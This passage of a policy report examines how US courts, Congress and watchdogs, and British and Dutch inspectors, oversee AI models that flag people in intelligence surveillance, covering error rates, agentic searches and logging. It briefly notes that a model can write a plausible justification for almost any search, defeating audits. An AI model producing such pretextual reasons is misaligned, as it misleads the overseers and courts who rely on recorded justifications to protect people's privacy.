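| Querying | How staff search the raw data | Finding, ranking or filtering messages |

The targeting standard is much lower than probable cause. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that an NSA analyst must reasonably believe the person is a foreigner abroad. If the analyst cannot establish nationality, the NSA presumes the person is foreign. The analyst must also make a fact-based judgment that this particular person is a reasonable source of foreign intelligence. The FISC would see this rule but not the software's flag. A flag that is right one time in 90 should not meet the standard alone, but one that is right half the time might.

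The court checks whether the procedures, as written, satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and then whether the agencies are likely to follow them. It sometimes refuses to approve them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes its decision a month earlier on a new certification for drug trafficking. Targets under that certification needed no link to a foreign power, so the agencies were likely to collect many more irrelevant messages involving Americans. The court found the safeguards for searching and sharing those messages inadequate. If it were told about a model's flags, the court could also find that they required extra safeguards.

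### Is it a search if nobody reads the result?

Courts have not settled whether software "searches" a message under the Fourth Amendment if no person reads it. The FISC addressed part of this question in April 2023, when the NSA asked to separate processing from querying.

The NSA's definition of processing includes automatic steps designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" raw data. A step falls outside the definition if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the system itself uses the information for an investigation or analysis. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples of processing. The court approved the change, reasoning that such steps intrude on privacy much less than human review does and might even protect it.

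In April 2024 the court extended this reasoning to a CIA tool that processes Section 702 data as it arrives. The tool returns results only when an analyst chooses to include it in a search. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* notes that the tool is meant to help staff review large volumes of information, and that the published opinion redacts the details. The *Texas Law Review* note suggests that the tool probably resembles a search engine built on a language model. This guess is reasonable, but no public FISC opinion seems to discuss language models by name.

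Some argue that scanning is harmless because a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy until a person learns something. The legal scholar Orin Kerr also ties privacy intrusions to human observation, although he leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because the technology is so opaque. The FISC raised a problem with this argument: an algorithm could add an American to a no-fly list without anyone reading the underlying messages. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* therefore proposes a broader test, under which a system intrudes on privacy if it makes private information observable outside itself, for example by causing someone to be refused boarding.

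Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models for this surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. This could happen if software scans everyone's messages to select whose messages a person will read, because legal scrutiny applies only to the reading.

The FISC's position makes sense for an index that treats every message alike, but it is less convincing for a label such as "possible courier", which is already a judgment about someone. Under the NSA's definition, attaching that label to an American's emails seems to count as processing until someone sees it.

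### Does an AI system's retrieval count as a query?

An analyst who types an American's name into the database is clearly running a query. The FISC treats everything from the search term to the result as a single action, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm inspects what comes back. So an AI agent that searches the data, reads the messages and reports its findings is very probably running queries too.

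Before each query, somebody must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad, and record a factual reason. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that this effectively keeps AI from running queries without an analyst, because a model would probably have to read the protected data before it could explain why the search was justified. That conclusion seems too strong, since an agent that found a phone number in an unclassified court file could record its reason before searching. The greater danger is that a model can write a plausible reason for almost any search, so an auditor would have to check the court file as well as the recorded reason.

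Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent one approved question, and the agent runs 60 searches to answer it, eight of them using Americans' names. If only the analyst's question counts as a query, one reason is enough for all 60 searches. If each search counts as a query, each needs its own reason, and the eight using Americans' names must also meet the extra rules for Americans. The second reading fits the FISC's reasoning better, but no public ruling has settled the matter.

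Searching by label could create the same gap as asking a question that names nobody. The extra rules apply to search terms associated with an American. A search for everyone labelled "possible courier" contains no such term, although its results may include Americans.

The court's March 2026 ruling on filtering tools would be the best guide to these questions, but it is still secret. Goitein told The American Prospect that it was unclear how staff using the FBI's tools identified particular Americans. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law by withholding the ruling.

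### Can a model's score support probable cause?

The Supreme Court describes probable cause as a "fair probability" and has declined to attach a number to it. Judges consider all the evidence together, so a software-generated score would not have to establish probable cause by itself. They already accept tips from informants with unknown error rates.

The closest precedent may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. Florida's highest court had required records of how often the dog was wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and held that good results in training or certification can be enough, provided the defendant has a chance to challenge them. The government could argue by analogy that a model which passed a controlled test is reliable enough to cite.

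But a dog usually sniffs a car that an officer already has some reason to stop, whereas SKYNET scored 55 million phones. At that scale, even a model that did well in a controlled test could be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. The dog's handler can also be cross-examined in open court, while a FISC judge normally hears only from the government.

A judge who doesn't know how often a model's flags are wrong could badly misjudge the rest of the evidence. Suppose the flags are right once in 90 times, and the FBI also has emails of a kind that real agents are 20 times as likely to send as innocent people. The odds that the flagged person is an agent start at 1 to 89, and the emails raise them to 20 to 89, a probability of about 18 percent. If the flags were right half the time, the same emails would raise the probability to about 95 percent, but the affidavit could read identically in both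 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the emails are new evidence. If the model flagged the person because of those emails, the affidavit would present the same evidence twice. The government should therefore disclose what material the model was given and how often its flags are right. If the government doesn't know how often they are right, the judge should give the flag little weight beyond the evidence behind it.

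### Who can question the government's account?

Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint *amici curiae*, outside advisers with security clearances, to address important legal questions. They can be technologists as well as lawyers. A 2024 law requires amici to take part in every yearly Section 702 review, according to a report by PCLOB staff. The law also provides for a court-designated lawyer to scrutinise individual applications aimed at Americans.

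These changes make the proceedings less one-sided, but amici have little time. For the 2025 review, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed two amici on 21 January, and they filed their brief on 11 February. The court directed them to questions about drug intelligence and had to rule by 18 March. Three weeks might be enough to analyse a definition, but it is a short time to evaluate a model, especially if the amici have to ask the government for every test result.

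Amici also cannot question a tool the government has not disclosed. The court could reduce this problem by ordering the government to mark every model-generated fact in an application and to list each year the models it uses on Section 702 data. The court made a similar demand after the alert list failed. Agencies could fairly object that marking every machine translation would bury the judge in notices, so the marking requirement could cover only judgments about a person's identity, role or intentions.

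### Why do other courts seldom decide?

People who suspect that an agency is watching them can sue in an ordinary federal court, but they must first show *standing*, a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to likely targets abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four, holding that their fear of interception was too speculative and that the money they spent to avoid surveillance did not count as an injury. Someone who suspected that a secret model had scored them would find it even harder to show standing.

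Even plaintiffs with better evidence can lose because of the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that the NSA must be copying some of its huge volume of international traffic. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

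In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), Muslim men in California said that an informant had spied on them for the FBI. They argued that a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that lets judges examine secret evidence in private displaces the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it does not.

These barriers have a legitimate purpose, because if anyone could sue to find out whether the NSA was monitoring them, a foreign spy could too. But the barriers also hinder people a model wrongly flagged. Having a judge examine the evidence privately would protect the secret without always ending the case.

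Criminal defendants are in a stronger position because the government must notify them if it intends to use evidence obtained or derived from this surveillance. According to the ACLU, which opposes these searches, the government initially concealed its use of Section 702 from several defendants and changed course only after the practice became public.

### The Hasbajrami case

One of those defendants was Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, whom the law protects like a citizen. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) recounts that he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years. After he was imprisoned, the government revealed that some of its evidence came from earlier, warrantless collection under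 Section 702.

A judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his guilty plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping the right to appeal. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that the government may collect an American's emails without a warrant when it lawfully targets a foreigner at the other end. But it treated a later search of those emails as a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The court compared searching such a large store to a general warrant, and sent the case back to find out what the FBI had searched for.

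In a ruling published in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that searching the data for information about an American presumptively requires a warrant. She rejected the government's argument for a foreign intelligence exception because the FBI had run the searches over many months, with no emergency that would have made a warrant impractical. But she allowed the evidence because agents in 2011 had followed court-approved procedures in good faith, so Hasbajrami lost the case.

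Lawfare points out that the ruling stands alone. The FISC reviews the programme as a whole and holds that limits on targeting, storage and searching make individual warrants unnecessary. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* agrees with the FISC, arguing that data collected for foreign intelligence reveals much less about an American than a seized phone would. That is probably true of most people, but less so of a journalist or an immigrant who often writes to people the NSA is watching. ODNI objects on practical grounds that a search is often the first step in assessing a threat, before anyone could have probable cause.

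The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026). If it upholds Hall's ruling, its decision would not bind the FISC, which could keep approving searches without warrants while trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont excluded the results. The ruling could also leave a gap, because an agent would need a warrant to search for an American by name but might not need one to search for an AI-generated label that led to the same person.

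### From a flag to a trial

A hypothetical case shows how much of a model's role each court would see. Hale, an American freight broker in New Jersey, exchanges emails with a manager at Port Kessa.

1. **Collection:** the NSA targets the manager under Section 702 and collects Hale's emails to him.
2. **Flag:** a model labels Hale a "possible purchasing agent" for Country A's military. Its labels of this kind are right once in 90 times. The NSA passes the label to the FBI.
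3. **Search:** an FBI analyst gives the label as the reason for a search, gets approval, and reads 12 of Hale's emails about pump parts.
4. **Individual order:** the FBI tells the FISC that "intelligence reporting" identifies Hale as a purchasing agent, and describes the emails. The judge authorises a wiretap.
5. **Charges:** on a recorded call, Hale admits to falsifying a customs form, and prosecutors charge her.

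Investigators gathered evidence in Hasbajrami's case in much the same way. Just Security reports that they retrieved Section 702 data through searches, then used it to obtain individual orders.

| Who | What they would learn | What they might never learn |
|---|---|---|
| FISC judge in the yearly review | That the NSA uses software to label messages | Hale's name, and how often the labels are right |
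| FISC judge who authorises the wiretap | Hale's name, the emails and the "reporting" | That the reporting was a model's label |
| Trial judge | The full application and any Section 702 records the government provides | How the model reached its label |
| Hale's lawyer | That the government used this surveillance, and the recordings it plans to play | The application, the label and the reason for the search |

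Hale's lawyer can ask the trial judge to exclude the recordings. If the Attorney General then swears that disclosing the application would harm national security, the judge will normally review it without the defence. The lawyer could argue that the FBI misled the FISC, but would have to do so without having read the application. In 2014 an appeals court in Chicago overturned the first order to show such an application to defence lawyers.

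The trial judge is therefore best placed to discover the model's role, and might only need to ask what "intelligence reporting" meant. If it meant a label with a 1-in-90 record, the judge could remove it from the application and decide whether the emails alone would have justified the wiretap. Even if they would not, prosecutors could argue that the agents had relied on the FISC's order in good faith.

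If the wiretap had recorded only conversations about pumps, the FBI would probably have closed the case without telling Hale. The model wrongly flags 89 people for each one it flags correctly, and the FBI would probably close their cases without telling them, too. Few of them would appear in court, so trial judges would mostly see the flags that led to charges and could easily think the model is much more reliable than it is.

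## What can Congress and US watchdogs find out?

Unlike a trial judge, Congress can ask about all of a model's flags, including those on people who were never charged. The House and Senate intelligence committees do most of this oversight. They have broad rights to information, but they depend on the agencies to tell them which systems exist and how well those systems work.

### How the committees learn about a system

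The National Security Act requires agency heads to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned activities and significant failures. Agencies must also hand over material that a committee requests. Both duties allow for the protection of sensitive sources and methods, which gives an agency some room to delay or narrow an answer. The agency also makes the first decision about whether a new AI model is "significant". In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert action (operations that hide the US role) to eight congressional leaders.

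Congress receives much of this information in closed briefings. Officials choose what to present, and members cannot discuss the details with outside experts who lack a clearance.

The committees' control of money gives them more leverage. Agencies may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has authorised it, usually in a yearly intelligence authorisation act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the request for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion. The breakdown is in a classified annex, which any senator may read. A committee could use the annex to withhold, say, a quarter of a programme's money until the agency reported how often the programme's flags were right, and the public would not know.

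Even committee members can find it hard to raise a concern. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed two changes to the annex because certain classified activities troubled him. Nothing public links those activities to AI. The Republican chair, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee backed him 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted the changes five days before the meeting, and that he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member.

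Committees also learn from whistleblowers. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who passes it through the agency head to the committees. The employee can also contact the committees directly, but must first get the director's instructions for doing so securely. A director could block the contact by never replying. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would let the employee go ahead after seven days without an answer. Wyden welcomed this but pointed out that some whistleblowers don't want the director to see their complaint, for fear of retaliation. The committee rejected his amendment to add further protections, again by 9 to 8.

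If an analyst believed that a model was flagging the wrong people, the agency could also dispute that this was an urgent concern. The term covers serious problems and abuses but not differences of opinion about policy, and the agency could describe a high error rate as either a serious problem or a policy disagreement.

### What can a committee demand about a model?

If the Senate committee heard about the model that labelled Hale, the freight broker, a "possible purchasing agent", it could request the test results, the legal opinions and a list of every label from the past year. It could also question the NSA's director under oath. But its staff would not normally have an account on the system, so they could not change the inputs to see how the output changed.

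The committees also lack people and time. Each has a few dozen staff, few of them engineers, who have to cover satellites, spies, cyber operations and budgets as well as AI. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. If a committee met for four hours a week, 35 weeks a year, and discussed only the CIA's AI projects, of which there are at least 300, it would have at most 28 minutes a year for each.

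A committee can get around some of this by ordering a test. It could pick 200 of the model's labels at random, have the NSA investigate each one, and ask the inspector general to check the results. If only two were right, the share of correct labels overall would probably be below 4 percent, and the committee would know that the label alone should never justify a search. The committee would have to choose the sample itself, because the NSA might pick cases that had led to charges.

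### What has Congress required so far?

Since fiscal 2023, Congress has dealt with intelligence agencies' AI mainly through the yearly authorisation acts.

| Fiscal year | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The DNI must set AI policies and testing standards | Law |
| 2024 | A new unit helps agencies adopt new technology | Law, but the Senate's 2027 bill would abolish the unit |
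| 2025 | The NSA's AI Security Center gets a basis in statute | Law |
| 2026 | Agencies must track how well AI performs and may not use DeepSeek | Law |
| 2027 (Senate) | Advance reports on new uses, labels for targeting, guidance on AI agents, and analytic standards in statute | Approved in committee, 14–3 |
| 2027 (House) | A chief AI officer for the intelligence community and more money for frontier models | Approved in committee |

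Congress passed the 2026 act as part of that year's defence act (U.S. Congress) and may do so again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. The two committees' versions differ, so the AI provisions described here may not all become law.

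Section 705 is probably the most useful provision for overseers in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill. Every 180 days, the DNI would have to tell the committees about any "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the following year. Each report would have to cover the use's risks, the tests already done, the tests still needed, and whether the agency can pay for them. If this had been law in 2025, the committees would probably have heard about the CIA's AI-generated report before the agency produced it.

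The section still has gaps. It doesn't explicitly require agencies to report error rates. A use counts as novel if the capability is missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or is "high-impact" under executive branch policy. An agency that retrained an approved model to look for a different kind of suspect could argue that none of these criteria applied. NSPM-11 has since rescinded the framework that defined "high-impact" for intelligence agencies. Unless a new policy defines the term, agencies may have to use the definition for ordinary government systems or treat the category as empty. An agency could also think of a new use just after one report and deploy it five months later, before the next report was due.

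Other sections concern intelligence that could inform lethal strikes. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, credits Kelly, a Democrat on the committee, with measures to make the use of AI in such intelligence more transparent. Under section 706, a label would have to name the model and its task, give a contact for questions, and stay visible to everyone who later handled the data. A reader who saw "courier" would then know a model chose the word. But section 706 would not cover a label used only for surveillance, such as Hale's.

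Section 702 of the bill (unrelated to the surveillance law of the same number) would require the DNI to review how AI supports lethal targeting and report within 180 days. The report would have to be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. It would cover the tools, how autonomous they are, and whether a person must review their output before anyone else receives it. The public would learn far more than it knows now, although the DNI would be reviewing agencies that the DNI oversees.

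The bill also addresses *agentic* AI, systems that choose and carry out their own actions. The DNI would have to review how these systems get access to information, including whether agencies can trace each action to a cleared person, and then issue guidance. The DNI would have to consider requiring logs of every action and its inputs, but would not have to require them. An inspector could use such logs to reconstruct, for example, the 60 searches an agent ran to answer one question. The bill's definition of agentic AI excludes software that only advises a person, such as a tool that drafts key judgments. A separate requirement to track AI "incidents" covers security breaches. If an AI invented a meeting in an assessment, that would not count as an incident unless tampering caused it.

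Section 603 would put most of ICD 203 into law, so a DNI could add to the standards but not contradict them. Most products would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainty and alternatives. The President's Daily Brief would not need one, although the President has the most to lose from a hidden weakness in the analysis. Section 603 covers only products that draw on several types of intelligence, so it would not apply to a machine-made report based on satellite images alone. It also keeps ICD 203's assumption that the author is human.

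### Section 702 of the surveillance law

Congress can also give a surveillance power an expiry date, so that the government has to justify renewing it. Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF, describes an overnight stand-off that ended with a ten-day extension. Members of both parties were holding out for, at least, a requirement that the FBI get a warrant to access the data. A further extension ran until 12 June.

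The leadership of ODNI then became an issue in the negotiations. Senate Democrats warned that putting Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, in charge would make an extension harder to pass (DiMolfetta, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*, 2026). Seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal (Bullis, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*, 2026). A temporary extension also failed, with opposition from both parties (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

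The FISC's March orders outlasted the deadline, which softened the effect of the lapse. By mid-July, lawmakers seemed in no rush to act (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted to revive the law through the defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the law out of any must-pass bill (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, 2026). None of the division titles in the 8 December draft mentions surveillance, but the division called "Other Matters" could cover it. Section 702 therefore still appears to be lapsed.

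AI seems to have played little part in this fight, which was mostly about warrants and Pulte. Congress missed an opportunity, because the FISC had objected in March to the agencies' tools for filtering raw data. The intelligence committees should have received that ruling even though the public has not. Congress could also have settled whether a warrant rule should cover searches by AI-generated label.

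### The privacy board

The PCLOB was meant to provide some of the sustained attention that the committees don't have time to give. It has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. The board can obtain classified records, interview officials and publish reports, but it cannot order an agency to change anything. Its mandate is counterterrorism, so it would have no obvious basis for reviewing a model used to find military purchasing agents. Congress has also denied it a right to information about covert action.

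In December 2020 the board approved a classified report on XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool that analysts use to search intercepted internet traffic. One member, Travis LeBlanc, voted against the report. In a statement that the government later declassified, he complained that the majority had not asked how many Americans the programme affected, how much data it analysed or how much it cost. His complaint suggests that a watchdog with access to secrets can still miss basic facts if it doesn't ask for them. A review of an AI system would need to ask the same questions, and also how often the system's output was wrong.

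In January 2025 President Trump fired three Democrats from the board: LeBlanc, computer scientist Edward Felten, and chair Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one member, two short of a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had also handled the NSA's alert list case, ruled their removal illegal (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The statute does not say when a president may remove members. Walton's opinion describes the board as an independent and nonpartisan body of experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

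On 1 July the appeals court suspended Walton's order while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to fire members of independent agencies (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). A blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), says the result ended those agencies' protection from removal. If that is right, LeBlanc and Felten will find it hard to win. But in November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with them.

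The board probably still lacks a quorum, so it cannot open a new investigation or issue a report in its own name, though its staff can continue existing work. Even if the president filled the empty seats, members would have a reason to avoid embarrassing him, because he could fire them at will.

### Congress's auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and employs its own technical specialists, but its access to intelligence agencies is limited. The Justice Department argued in 1988 that the law leaves intelligence oversight to the House and Senate intelligence committees. GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The intelligence community's directive on GAO, ICD 114, generally favours cooperation but lets agencies withhold information about core intelligence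 work.

GAO does not seem to have published an assessment of how well intelligence agencies' AI performs, but it has shown that it can examine the data behind the agencies' claims. In December 2025 it reported serious reliability problems in their figures on security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee shares GAO's concern that ODNI does not give agencies adequate guidance on assessing these data or properly review what they send. Measuring how long a clearance takes is much easier than counting a model's mistakes, so Congress should not rely on unaudited error rates either.

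A committee can also have GAO audit intelligence work directly. The same Senate report directs GAO to audit how intelligence agencies support the vetting of Chinese nationals who apply for student and research visas. If any of that vetting uses AI, the audit would be a good chance to find out how many applicants the software wrongly flags.

### Is a small circle enough?

Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House committee, argues that secrecy gives the committee a "heightened responsibility" because the public cannot watch the agencies itself (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). His committee mostly wants to strengthen the existing system. Its bill would stop agencies from concealing financial information from the committees and give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers. The committee approved the bill behind closed doors, as it usually does, according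 to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

There are good reasons to limit how many people have access. Couriers who learned which 80 features SKYNET used could change their habits. Every extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, and agencies will be more candid with overseers they trust.

*Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) proposes expanding the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, and adding independent oversight. *Guardrails for Democracy* (Starr, 2026) also calls on Congress to strengthen independent privacy oversight. For AI, such oversight would need ongoing access to the systems, regular reports of error rates, and a public inventory of uses. Congress has enacted none of these for intelligence agencies.

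A public inventory could disclose that the NSA uses a model to label possible purchasing agents without revealing the model's features or threshold. The government already publishes the number of FBI searches for Americans under Section 702. Error rates are more sensitive because a high rate of misses could encourage a target, which is a reason to give the rates to cleared overseers instead of publishing them.

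Standing access is the hardest of the three to arrange. Giving congressional staff a login to a live surveillance system would expose Americans' messages to even more people. It would be safer to give a few cleared engineers who work for Congress a separate copy of the model with test data. Section 704 of the Senate bill already proposes something similar for another purpose. It would open an NSA test-bed to academic and private researchers, who could examine companies' unreleased models with the companies' consent. If the NSA can do that safely for outsiders, it should be able to do it for the committees' staff.

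## How do other democracies oversee automated analysis?

Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia all let an outside body inspect their intelligence agencies, though they divide the work differently. Dutch inspectors have standing access to their agencies' live systems, which Congress lacks for U.S. intelligence agencies.

| | Who approves beforehand | Who inspects afterwards | Can inspectors enter the systems? | Published about AI |
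|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A minister, then a judge | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, during inspections | A definition of the AI that inspectors cover |
| Netherlands | A minister, then an independent commission, for most intrusive powers | A separate oversight committee | Yes, directly | A review of AI use, September 2026 |
| Canada | A minister, then the Intelligence Commissioner, for some collection and datasets | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | At some agencies; disputed at others | A review of automated passenger screening |
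| Australia | A minister | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Yes, with power to compel evidence | Little |

Most of these approvals cover collecting or keeping data. Nobody outside the agency normally approves a particular model before it starts scoring people.

### What European law requires

Britain and the Netherlands are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, decided on 25 May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's former rules on *bulk interception*, which means collecting communications in quantity and deciding afterwards which ones matter. The court described four stages:

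1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a time.
2. Software applies *selectors*, such as an email address, to pick some of them out.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors found.
4. The agency keeps, uses and shares the results.

The court accepted bulk interception in principle, but held that the intrusion on privacy grows with each stage, so a state needs safeguards throughout, including independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards. Britain's old rules failed because a minister approved the warrants without any independent check, applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use a selector linked to an identifiable person without prior approval inside the agency.

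The judgment is about search terms, so applying it to models takes some inference. A model that picks out messages does the same job as a selector, so the same safeguards should presumably apply. But an overseer cannot read a model the way they can read a list of search terms. The court thought it was impractical to list every selector in a warrant and asked only for categories. A government could therefore argue that "a model that finds couriers" is a sufficient category. That description would fit both SKYNET models, although one produced more than 20 times as many false alarms as the other.

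The rule on selectors linked to a person is more demanding. It would probably apply once an agency searched for the messages of phones that a model had flagged. With SKYNET's better model, that would have meant about 4,450 internal approvals, or 370 hours of work at five minutes each. But the approvals would come after the model had scored everyone, including the people it didn't flag.

European AI law adds little to this. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that agencies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it does apply if a police force uses the same software for ordinary crime. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international human rights law. The main constraints are therefore the 2021 judgment and each country's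 own intelligence law. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government also excludes the country's intelligence agencies.

### Britain's double lock

Britain had already replaced the rules that the court condemned. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant and a *judicial commissioner*, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and runs the inspections through an office known as IPCO. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that the judges refused one of the 239 warrants they considered in 2024 for bulk collection or for *bulk personal datasets*, which are large files mostly about people of no interest to the agencies.

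That number doesn't show whether the judges are too lenient, because an agency's own lawyers may stop weak applications before they reach the judges. The judges also asked for clarification in 93 cases of all kinds, and most of those applicants supplied enough information or revised the application.

In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told IPCO that it could not be sure where copies of intercepted data were or whether staff had deleted them on time. Judges had been approving MI5's warrants on the understanding that it followed the storage rules. The then commissioner called its handling of the data unlawful, and MI5 began a repair programme. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the failings went back to late 2014, but it left the warrants in place. The double lock had the same weakness as the FISC's approval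 of the NSA's alert list, because in both cases the judges depended on the agency's description of its own systems.

The tribunal has one clear advantage over American courts, which is that people can complain without proving that an agency watched them. The lack of such proof stopped the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. Still, someone who doesn't know that a model has flagged them has no particular reason to complain.

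A 2024 UK law loosened the rules on some bulk personal datasets. If people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, a judge can approve a whole category, and the agency can then add datasets to it without further approval from the judge. The agencies wanted this partly so that they could train models, and requiring a full warrant for data that anyone can download seems excessive. The risk is that datasets that reveal little separately can reveal a lot once a model combines them. The law also created a warrant for examining datasets held by other organizations, which a judge must approve.

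In 2024 IPCO also set out which AI its inspectors should look at. The list covers tools that help prepare applications, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep, share or delete. It includes AI features inside ordinary commercial software, so it is harder to avoid than ICD 505, which exempts most free public tools. Inspectors now use the list, but IPCO's chapter on technology gives no example of a model they tested or a mistake they found.

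Six outside experts, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, advise the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office on technology. In 2024 some of them joined inspections at MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ to give advice and gain experience. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reasonably asks whether such a small group is a match for these agencies, and the published record doesn't show whether it is.

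Inspectors can also be denied documents. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary withheld documents from the commissioner, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner objected, and the government released them in September 2024. A similar delay in releasing a model's test results could make an inspection pointless, because the agency might have replaced the model by then.

Money also limits oversight. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 is £15.3 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. The *Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) refers to the "long-standing inadequacy" of the committee's own governance, resources and remit, but welcomes the first signs of action.

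### What Dutch inspectors found

The Netherlands assigns approval and inspection to separate bodies. The TIB, a commission, reviews ministers' permission for most intrusive powers, such as hacking and phone taps. The CTIVD, the oversight committee, inspects the civilian service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD). According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems, and can question staff under oath and bring in experts.

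The Dutch services mostly rely on a general power to process data when they analyse bulk datasets they already hold. The law forbids them to act against a person solely because of an automated analysis, but the word "solely" makes this rule as easy to get around as the one in the rescinded American framework.

In June 2026 the committee completed an investigation of these datasets. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) describes several cases in which staff could open restricted data without authority, or after their authority had ended. Some departments also did not apply the limits on access and storage when they used bulk data for support work, which the services consider to include improving models. The services treated this work as exempt, but the committee found no such exemption in the law and called the practice unlawful.

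Inspectors also read the usage logs for a selection of datasets and found no sign of improper algorithms or other irregular use. But the datasets held identifying details that staff looked up by specific search terms, so the check provides little evidence about software that searches for patterns. The committee also judged the services' logging inadequate for establishing who had used which data.

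The two responsible ministers replied on 1 July. In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) accepted most of the recommendations at least partly, promised better logging, and conceded that the exemption had no legal basis. They added that the exempt datasets are mainly technical, contain very little personal data and do not go to intelligence teams in bulk. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, in *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), infers that the services are using people's data to develop AI that will collect and analyse still more of it. The committee's findings support the point about legality, but they don't show what the improved models do, so the claim about AI remains a guess.

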